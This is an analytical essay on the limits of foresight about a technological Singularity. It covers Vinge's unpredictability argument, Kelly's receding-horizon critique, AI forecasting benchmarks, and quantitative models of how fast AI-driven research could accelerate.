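Bostrom pointed out that if Unpredictability holds, we have no reason to try to make the world after the Singularity go well, because we can't foresee how present actions will affect it. Suppose a government must choose between two AI policies, and each possible aftermath is as likely under one as under the other. Then the aftermath gives it no reason to prefer either policy. Safety research and recklessness would matter only for their effects before the breakthrough.

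Vinge didn't accept this consequence. He compared people to someone about to set off an avalanche, who can influence its course at the start, but he added that the right nudge may not be clear. In 1998 he said that if takeoff is soft, speculating about superhuman minds is "a matter of life and death".

The computer scientist Anders Sandberg had a similar worry about how the idea affects discussion. Damien Broderick and Hanson both quoted his earlier complaint that many discussions stop when someone says we can't predict anything after the Singularity, much as a religious believer might end an argument with "It is the Will of God".

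Bostrom's and Sandberg's points are about the effects of believing in the wall, so they aren't evidence that it doesn't exist. If nobody could learn anything about the aftermath, it would be sensible to stop asking. But people who study the aftermath will only have wasted some effort if the wall turns out to be real, whereas people who give up may lose their only chance to influence what happens if it isn't. Hanson added that knowing nothing about a subject now doesn't mean we couldn't learn something by working on it, so ruling out inquiry requires a much stronger argument than present ignorance.

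### What limits and goals leave out

Vinge's case is much stronger without the claim of total ignorance. He can accept that we know some physical limits, and perhaps some general goals, and still argue that these leave out nearly everything people care about.

The argument distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a person's but runs much faster, so we can predict a fair amount about it by imagining what we would do with more time. A "strongly superhuman" mind differs from ours in quality. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would arrive at any human insight. If it wouldn't, we can't work out what a strongly superhuman mind would think by imagining a very fast person. Hanson would say that we have abstract thought, which dogs and goldfish lack. But people didn't know what dogs were missing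 until they had it themselves, and we may be missing something too.

Vinge's critics conceded part of his argument. After listing physical and mathematical limits, Nielsen admitted that they were arguably not so interesting, and he wasn't sure we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. Twentieth-century experience had shown how hard such changes were to predict even in our own society. Bostrom granted that we might know exactly what a superintelligence valued and still be unable to work out what it would build. If it wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we might not know which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, or be able to imagine what living in such a universe would feel like.

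The chess example can also support Vinge's argument. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing, but has no idea whether a particular pawn will still be on the board at the end. Asking whether you will have a job after superhuman AI arrives, or whether your country will still exist, is like asking about that pawn. The AI's overall plan may settle such questions only as a by-product, and knowing that the AI will win doesn't help much in answering them.

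Some questions might lose their meaning after a breakthrough. Demographers can forecast how many people will be alive in 2100, but if minds could copy themselves, merge and split again, as Vinge expects, the number would depend on what counts as one person. Vinge thinks the new era would also be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, fairly stable minds that can exchange only a little information. A forecast can't be scored if nobody can say what would make it true, so the foresight horizon for such a question is undefined.

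Forecasts that look reliable today could also become unreliable. Astronomers can predict the eclipse of 2903 because the Moon follows simple laws and nobody can interfere with it. If someone dismantled the Moon for building material before then, there would be no eclipse, even though the laws of physics had not changed. The forecast relies on those laws and on nobody having both the power and the wish to interfere with the Moon.

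This version of the argument seems right about many details. It is less convincing about the largest questions, such as whether humanity survives, which is more like asking who will win a chess game than where a pawn will move. The answer would depend mainly on what the new minds wanted and how much power they had. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that we can expect profound changes even though we can't say what ideas and intentions superintelligent beings will have. But we need to know something about their intentions to tell whether those changes will be good.

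Goldfish had no part in making humans, but people will build at least the first of these minds and can examine earlier systems before building smarter ones. If people learn to tell what goals such systems have and how those goals change as the systems improve, they could forecast the answers to the largest questions reasonably well, though not the details. Otherwise, Clemmensen's objection applies to the largest questions too.

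## Whether the horizon moves forward as time passes

The date at which foresight ends is today's date plus the length of the foresight horizon. If forecasters could see 15 years ahead in both 1990 and 2020, their foresight ended in 2005 the first time and 2035 the second. A horizon that moves forward like this is a receding horizon, and nobody reaches it. A wall at a fixed date gets a year closer every year, so people eventually reach it.

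### Chislenko's Concept Horizon

Alexander Chislenko, one of thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea for Hanson in 1998, wanted to replace the word "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He liked the term because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and an "ever-elusive position". Different people therefore have different horizons at the same time. Chislenko thought that most people had never tried to understand how technology and society were changing, so for them the Singularity had already arrived. A future with more and smarter machines would look about as confusing to them as the present did. Research groups with good models of the whole system might see much further.

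Chislenko also distrusted the trends that people use to date the Singularity. They first watched population, which for a while followed a "law" of ever-faster growth. When population growth slowed they plotted energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He suspected that people pay most attention to whatever is just about to peak, and then see all of history as preparation for its explosion. (He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.)

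Vinge agreed that people do this, but thought computing power deserved special attention because it is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. The AI systems of 2026 are good evidence that he was right about computing power.

### Kelly's mirage and Kurzweil's reply

The best-known argument that the horizon recedes is *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium by Kevin Kelly, who later proposed the Maes-Garreau law. Kelly calls the Singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". Kurzweil (2006) accepted a surprising amount of this argument in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

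Kelly's mathematical argument is that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth seems flat for a long time and then shoots upward, but where it shoots upward depends on where the chart ends. If something doubles every five years, half of all its growth happened in the last five years, whether the chart ends in 1906, 2006 or 3006. Kelly reproduces charts by Philip Winston that show this. In the first, the curve turns vertical 30 years from now. When Winston extends it by ten years, the part that looked vertical lies almost flat, and a new vertical part appears at the new end. On a logarithmic scale, the whole curve is a straight line with no special point on it.

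Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere. He replied that "singularity" was a metaphor for the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past even though nothing there is infinite. He added that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the Internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with enormous consequences, although the curve looked identical on a logarithmic chart.

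I think Kurzweil is right in this exchange. Kelly shows that the shape of an exponential curve doesn't give a date, but the curve still reaches any particular level on a fixed date. If computers must become about 1,000 times more powerful to match the brain, and their power doubles every five years, they will get there in 50 years. A year from now, 49 years will remain. Kurzweil's forecast used a level, 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain, so its date doesn't recede, though it does depend on his estimate of that level. His four methods gave answers between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶, and if computing power doubled every year, that range alone would move the date by almost seven years.

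The event horizon metaphor also partly allows for a horizon that seems to recede, like a mirage. *The event horizon is near*, a short unsigned note, says that the horizon always seems further down to someone falling into a black hole. In general relativity, though, that person still crosses it after a finite time by their own watch.

Kelly next argues from Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. The chart stopped about 30 years before the present, so the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, which implied that the Singularity was already happening. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the Singularity happening then.

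Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster can legitimately extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then must check that new technologies are available to keep the trend going. He had drawn the chart only to show that evolution and technology had accelerated.

Kelly is right about the axes of Kurzweil's chart. On a logarithmic scale of "years ago", the distance from ten years ago to one year ago equals the distance from one year ago to a tenth of a year ago, so the line never reaches the present. But he is wrong to treat this as a chart of exponential growth, which would be straight only if the time axis were linear. A 45-degree line on this chart means that the gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time since they happened.

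The point about Franklin is partly right. Two hundred years barely change the position of something that happened a million years ago, so the older part of Franklin's chart would have looked the same. But suppose the gap between events had always been a tenth of the time left until 2006. In 1800 the gap would still have been about 20 years, so Franklin's line would have levelled off near its end. It would have run straight down to 1800 only if he had listed recent events more densely than old ones. People tend to find recent events important, and this may have shaped Kurzweil's list too. The chart is therefore weak evidence for any date, including the present.

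Kelly argues, most importantly in his view, that nobody notices such a transition while living through it. Language changed everything, but people acquired it gradually. Kelly imagines a caveman telling his friends that they are using words, and the friends assuming he has been drinking. Kelly therefore expected the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new slowly developed, which people would recognise only afterwards.

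Kurzweil didn't answer this directly. He agreed that the Singularity is not a discrete event, but maintained that the growth is explosive. His closest reply was his Internet example, in which people who had ignored the Arpanet did notice the Internet.

Whether people notice a transition depends largely on how long it takes compared with a human lifetime. Language presumably took many generations, so nobody could remember life before it. Anyone over 50 can remember life before the web. Kelly's argument therefore assumes a slow takeoff, and it would fail for one that lasted two years. It is also about noticing a transition, which is different from foreseeing it, since someone could forecast a gradual change accurately and still not notice when it arrived.

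### Vinge's approaching wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that the wall science-fiction writers saw across the future was getting closer. Once, only galactic empires had seemed to belong to the time after humans, but by the 1990s even empires of a few planets did.

If the horizon is a fixed date, it gets only one year closer each year. The writers' estimates fell from millions of years to a few decades within a working lifetime, so the passage of time can't explain the change. They had changed their minds about where the horizon was, and they might have been wrong to do so.

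As another sign, Vinge wrote that radical ideas took decades to spread into the wider culture when he started writing, but seemed to take about eighteen months by 1993. He acknowledged that he might be losing his imagination as he aged, though he saw the same thing happening to others. Even if he was right that ideas were spreading faster, this doesn't show that anyone's forecasts had got worse.

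### Sullivan's moving observer

Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, thought that much of the puzzle was a matter of perspective, because progress is bewildering if you imagine watching it while standing still. His extreme example was a chimpanzee as Cro-Magnon people drive it extinct, and a milder one was isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society. But people who create new technology or eagerly follow it keep updating their picture of the world. Sullivan found it "unsupported and implausible" that even they would be unable to follow the Singularity as it happened.

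This is a reasonable point about understanding, but keeping up with change is easier than forecasting it. An engineer who reads every important paper may understand this month's AI well and still have little idea what next year's will do. Taking part does seem to help somewhat with forecasting. On the LEAP panel, experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters and the public did, though nobody on the panel gained decades of foresight that way.

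People can also participate only if progress is slow enough for them to follow. Sullivan accepted that beings who think a thousand times faster than people might "swamp us all". Such beings would do a year's worth of human thinking in less than nine hours, so even a person eager to follow their work would miss most of a year of it by sleeping through the night.

### What arithmetic can settle

None of these writers gives a rule for how far ahead people can forecast. One plausible rule is that they can forecast across a fixed amount of technological change, because the world becomes unfamiliar when technology changes, not just when years pass. Suppose forecasters can see ahead three doublings of some measure of technology, an eightfold increase. How the horizon moves then depends on the kind of growth.

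Under exponential growth with a doubling time of five years, the level at time *t* is:

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/5)

The foresight horizon *L* is the time *x*(*t*) takes to grow eightfold. Since *x* doubles every five years, setting *x*(*t* + *L*) = 8*x*(*t*) gives 2^(*L*/5) = 8 = 2³, so *L* = 15 years. The date *t* cancels, so the horizon is 15 years ahead at every date, which is Kelly's mirage.

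Hyperbolic growth is faster. The level heads for infinity at a definite date *T*:

*x*(*t*) = *C* / (*T* − *t*)

It grows eightfold when the time left until *T* has fallen to an eighth of what it was:

*T* − *t* − *L* = (*T* − *t*)/8, so *L* = ⅞(*T* − *t*)

Foresight always reaches seven eighths of the time left. With 20 years left, for example, the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5, for a total of 17.5 years.

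| Time left until *T* | Foresight horizon | Where foresight ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 17.5 years | 2.5 years before *T* |
| 10 years | 8.75 years | 15 months before *T* |
| 2 years | 1.75 years | 3 months before *T* |

Over the 18 years between the top and bottom rows, the end date of foresight moves forward by two years and three months, while the horizon becomes ten times shorter. The end date keeps getting closer to *T* but never passes it.

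More generally, the end date moves forward whenever the horizon shrinks by less than a year per year.

| Situation | The horizon's length, each year | Its end date, each year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Stays the same | Moves forward a year |
| Hyperbolic growth | Shrinks by 10.5 months | Moves forward 1.5 months |
| A wall at a fixed date | Shrinks by a year | Stays where it is |

Hyperbolic growth would seem much like a wall to a person living through it, because the horizon's movement in the two cases differs by only about six weeks a year.

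Neither exponential nor hyperbolic growth gives a visible warning. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out that hyperbolic growth has no moment at which it changes from slow to fast, because its growth rate rises smoothly. But an observer can calculate how near *T* is by measuring that rate. In the hyperbolic formula it equals 1/(*T* − *t*), so it is 5% a year with 20 years left and 50% a year with two left. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so measuring it doesn't show the observer's position on the curve. Kelly's claim that the Singularity always looks equally near is therefore true only of exponential growth.

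Growth only slightly faster than exponential can have a definite *T* that is too far away to matter much. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates what happens when the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached, *A*. If the speed is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential and there is no singular date. If it is proportional to *A*², growth follows the hyperbola above, and even *A*^1.001 gives a singular date. Suppose *A* currently takes five years to double. The singular date is then 10 years away with *A*² and about 7,200 years away with *A*^1.001. In the second case, three doublings take 15 years, just as they would under exponential growth. So how strongly each improvement speeds up the next matters more than whether AI progress could be hyperbolic.

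*T* limits only forecasts based on extrapolating the curve. Nothing real becomes infinite, as Vinge stressed about his own Singularity, so the growth law must break down by *T* at the latest. Forecasters can still try to predict something about events after *T* from other evidence, such as physical limits or the goals of whoever is in charge.

### Does foresight reach a fixed amount of change?

The arithmetic holds only if forecasters can always see three doublings ahead. Farmer and Lafond's records of 53 technologies allow a rough test of this condition, and the result depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

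The assumption does badly for dates. The fitted relation between speed and noise implied that, with a 20-year record, dates 20 years ahead are no harder to forecast for a technology that improves by 50% a year than for one that improves by 10%, even though the faster one changes far more in that time.

The idea that the horizon is a fixed amount of change works better for forecasts of levels. It is roughly right there, though it somewhat overstates how far ahead fast technologies can be forecast. By the same relation, a forecast of how good the slower technology will be in 20 years is typically off by a factor of 1.8, and the error for the faster technology grows that large in only two years. The slower technology doubles almost three times in 20 years, and the faster one doubles about one and a half times in two. These figures compare different technologies, and a single technology that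 speeds up could be harder to forecast than any of them.

### AI systems as forecasters

Better forecasting could lengthen the horizon, and AI systems have recently begun to forecast about as well as the best people. The main benchmark for comparing the two is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. As Epoch AI explains, participants estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

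In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard the later questions were.

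An earlier trend forecast of this milestone was fairly accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that LLMs would reach parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They reached it about four months before the central date.

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus is a more direct test, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best AI forecasters scored against a team of ten professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

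| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such systems, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

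Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many ForecastBench market questions are easy to answer from databases. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a financial interest in this objection because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but its examples are fair and its customers do ask more unusual questions.

*The copier line* finds that a forecaster who copied the market price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect. Superforecasters scored about 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than copying. None did significantly better after correction for running 527 tests. The evidence that even the best forecasters beat the market is therefore rather weak.

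Lead time is the bigger limitation for the foresight horizon. A new system joins the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after submission, so its first ranking rests on forecasts no more than seven weeks ahead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several leading models were more accurate than prediction markets well before an event, but that markets were more accurate close to it because they absorbed news faster. This is mildly encouraging for longer lead times. But nobody can know how good AI systems are at 20-year forecasts until some of those forecasts come due or someone finds a convincing way to test them on the past.

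Knowing a trend exactly would extend the forecasting horizon by a limited amount. In the earlier model of a noisy trend with a 20-year record, a forecaster with this knowledge could look 40 years ahead with the same error that an ordinary forecaster has at 20 years. Looking further ahead without more error would require predicting the shocks to the trend. An AI system that has read about every factory under construction might predict some shocks that would surprise someone who has only a price chart.

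The gain is even smaller under hyperbolic growth. Suppose better tools extend foresight from three doublings to ten. Under exponential growth with a five-year doubling time, this lengthens the horizon from 15 years to 50. Under hyperbolic growth with two years left, it lengthens the horizon from 21 months to just under 24, because all the remaining doublings have to fit into those two years.

### New kinds of change

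Forecasters might also come to see fewer doublings ahead than before, because they rely heavily on how often similar things have happened, and a new kind of change has no such record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts doubt that AI is a special case, and a single surprise at 5% is weak evidence, but this one followed several years of errors in the same direction.

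Suppose people can foresee three doublings of technology in 2020 but only one in 2030, and technology keeps doubling every five years. The horizon falls from 15 years to 5, so in both years people can see as far as 2035. If the horizon shrank faster, its end date would move backwards, and people would lose confidence in forecasts they had made earlier. This may already have happened with some jobs. In 2015 most people would probably have been fairly sure that companies would still need plenty of programmers in 2030, and fewer would be sure of it now.

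AI forecasters are also less proven on conditional forecasts, which matter most for influencing the future. These give the probability of one thing *if* another happens, such as the chance of an accident if a government passes a certain law. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A government might pass the law because it already expects accidents, and in that case the law would be associated with a higher risk without causing it. The institute is studying this with the computer game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

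### If growth levels off

Growth often slows near a ceiling. The usual model is the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then flattens. The Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* notes that nobody can distinguish the early part of a logistic curve from an exponential. The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. A technology at 10% of its ceiling is therefore only 10% below the exponential, which is less than an ordinary year's noise for many technologies.

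The difference soon becomes large. A forecaster who extends the exponential from that point by three doublings expects the technology to reach about 80% or 90% of the ceiling, depending on how they fit the curve, but it actually reaches 47%. After the same length of time again, the forecast is about seven times too high.

World population is a real case, and it was growing hyperbolically. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes them as provocative in naming so exact a "Doomsday", and the day has now passed uneventfully. A simple hyperbola aimed at that date, starting from the 3 billion people of 1960, gives these forecasts:

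| Year | Forecast from the hyperbola | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 6 billion | about 5.6 billion |
| 2010 | 12 billion | about 7 billion |
| 2018 | 24 billion | about 7.7 billion |

Extrapolating the curve worked for one doubling, over 33 years, and then failed badly. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, use the same kind of analysis and put the singular date at 2052, give or take ten years. They note that population growth had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years before that date, and interpret the slowdown as the start of a transition to a new regime. The two predicted dates are also 26 years apart, which is another reason not to plan around either.

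Vinge imagined a possibility between exponential growth and a ceiling, in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. He didn't claim this was true, but thought it might explain a future in which the Singularity never came. If hardware kept doubling at a steady rate, software would improve by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. An eightfold improvement would then take seven times as long as all the progress so far had taken. It would take 70 years from year 10 and 140 years from year 20, so the end of foresight would move forward faster than time passes.

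If technology reaches a ceiling, three more doublings never happen, so the rule of fixed change implies an infinite foresight horizon. In 1993 Vinge thought that a world where hardware stopped improving would probably look like a golden age, and also the end of progress. Forecasts of that world's technology could be accurate a century ahead, but a forecast of no change would be equally accurate. Measured against that baseline, forecasters would have almost no foresight horizon.

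## What makes a takeoff slow or fast

AI systems that do AI research might speed it up more with every improvement, or they might give it one large boost that then fades. I. J. Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. But the boost could fade because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, leaving the harder ones.

### The feedback loop

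Which of these happens depends largely on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers.

To double the software's efficiency, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The amount of new research needed for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/*r*) times the amount needed for the one before. Meanwhile the number of AI researchers has doubled, which halves the time they need. So:

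time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, in months | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | All the doublings together take 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 … | All the doublings together take about 9 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
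| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 … | Growth slows |

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 12 / (1 − 0.707) = 41 months in total. This is the hyperbolic growth of the last section, which reaches infinity on a definite date. With *r* = 0.5, software improves by the same amount each year, so it is 16 times as efficient after 15 years and 17 times after 16.

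Small differences in *r* matter a lot when *r* is close to 1. All the doublings together take almost 23 years if *r* is 1.07, but nine years if it is 1.2.

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but in practice some of them would duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for this with a parameter *p*, which changes the factor to 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)). Progress still speeds up only if *r* is above 1, but their median *p* of 0.3 makes the acceleration much gentler. With *r* = 2, the doublings would take 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months, and the whole series would take ten years instead of 41 months.

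A widely noticed calculation from September 2026 depends heavily on this choice. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that fully automated research could make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The 76% comes from averaging historical estimates, and it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, which is hard to believe if researchers get in each other's way. If *r* stays at about 1.4 but *p* is 0.3, reaching a tenfold pace would take six years and 40 doublings, a trillionfold improvement in software.

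### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92 / 0.86, so *r* is about 1.07.

Others have made similar estimates for particular areas of AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the research behind the chess figure below. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by counting published papers.

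| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of the five ranges lies wholly above 1, and the central estimates depend heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision data. They doubled it to 2.8 because a more efficiently trained model is also more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger computers to help them find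 new techniques. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software improves. Each adjustment changed the estimate by more than the 0.2 that separates the final figure from the threshold of 1.

The measurements have problems too. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, and their figures imply an *r* of about 0.96. Tadepalli's 1.07 pools four estimates of efficiency growth. The most suitable of these would give about 1.36 by itself, but it is based on a few open models over a short period.

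Past software progress may also have needed growing hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain came from a handful of innovations that work better at larger scale, and that better data may account for most software progress. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a lot in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. If such gains stop when hardware stops growing, *r* would be lower in a software explosion than in the historical data.

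### More researchers or better ones

Measuring research effort with a single number also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do).

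An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability grows, AI can do nearly everything, but a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of task length. Long tasks are rare enough among METR's 96 that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining work. On this estimate, capability has been growing more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency has been growing at 1.07 times the required rate, barely above the threshold.

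Tadepalli then drew random values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times. An explosion followed in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other quantities together. An explosion never happened in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

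Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The range for each quantity is partly a matter of choice, and the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

### Computing power for experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 of them on a research task lasting up to eight hours. If AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does now, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten. But these AI researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas.

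*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends heavily on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the two are poor substitutes, and a fixed amount of computing power limits research however many researchers there are. A thousand astronomers who share one telescope can choose their targets more carefully than ten can, but they can't look at more of the sky. With σ below 1, an explosion would require returns so high that a fixed number of human researchers could produce one without AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

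The data don't settle whether a software explosion is possible. Tadepalli notes that Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well research labor can substitute for computing power range from not at all to easily. According to Chan and colleagues, the data rule out a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about huge models, but researchers already predict some results from very small tests, and AI might get better at doing so.

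Economists often assume an intermediate case in which σ is 1. More thinking always helps, but by less than it would if computing power grew too. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input, which means dividing *r* by three. Their figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates are also below 1. Davidson and Houlden put the share at half, and their 1.2 already allows for fixed computing power. The difference between these shares is big enough to decide whether progress speeds up.

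Automation could still give research a large boost if *r* were below 1. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. In a simple model with fixed computing power, this makes software progress about 15 times as fast, but they use a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They estimate a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Most of the speed in their median case comes from the initial boost, since *r* is only just above 1 at the start and falls as software approaches its limits.

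Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning to work backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. AI progress depends on both software and computing power, so if software alone caused the doubling, software progress must have become two to three times as fast. If thinking and experiments matter equally to software progress, the amount of thinking must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out faster at the new pace, so Cotra guesses that the amount of thinking grew about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, but Cotra's estimate assumes that AI caused the speed-up, and the public version of METR's report omits the reasons for believing that.

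### How long one round takes

The formula with *r* treats improvement as continuous. In practice, when AI researchers find an improvement, they have to train a new model with it before there are better AI researchers. A full training run takes about three months, although smaller improvements to an existing model take much less time.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines how rounds of AI self-improvement affect the growth curve. If each round takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year. Each multiplies the AI's ability by a finite amount, so the result may be enormous, but it can't be infinite. The curve can therefore have a vertical asymptote, a date at which it goes to infinity, only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

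For that to happen, rounds have to shrink towards zero, and they have to do so quickly enough:

| Length of each round, in months | Total time for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Infinite |
| 12, 6, 4, 3 … (12 divided by the number of the round) | Infinite |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … (each half the last) | 24 months |

In the middle row, rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. When rounds shrink this slowly, ability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round adds. If rounds shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite, ability reaches infinity in a finite time even if each round adds only a fixed or slowly falling amount.

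The example with *r* = 2 shows how soon this could matter. After five doublings, 34 of the 41 months have passed and the software is 32 times as efficient. The formula puts all further progress, up to infinity, in the last seven months, which is enough time for two full training runs.

Ord thinks rounds are very unlikely to get arbitrarily short. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that more efficient software also speeds up training and experiments, so developers might shorten the rounds. But it would be surprising if no step required some minimum time. Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds stop shrinking, and then level off near some limit.

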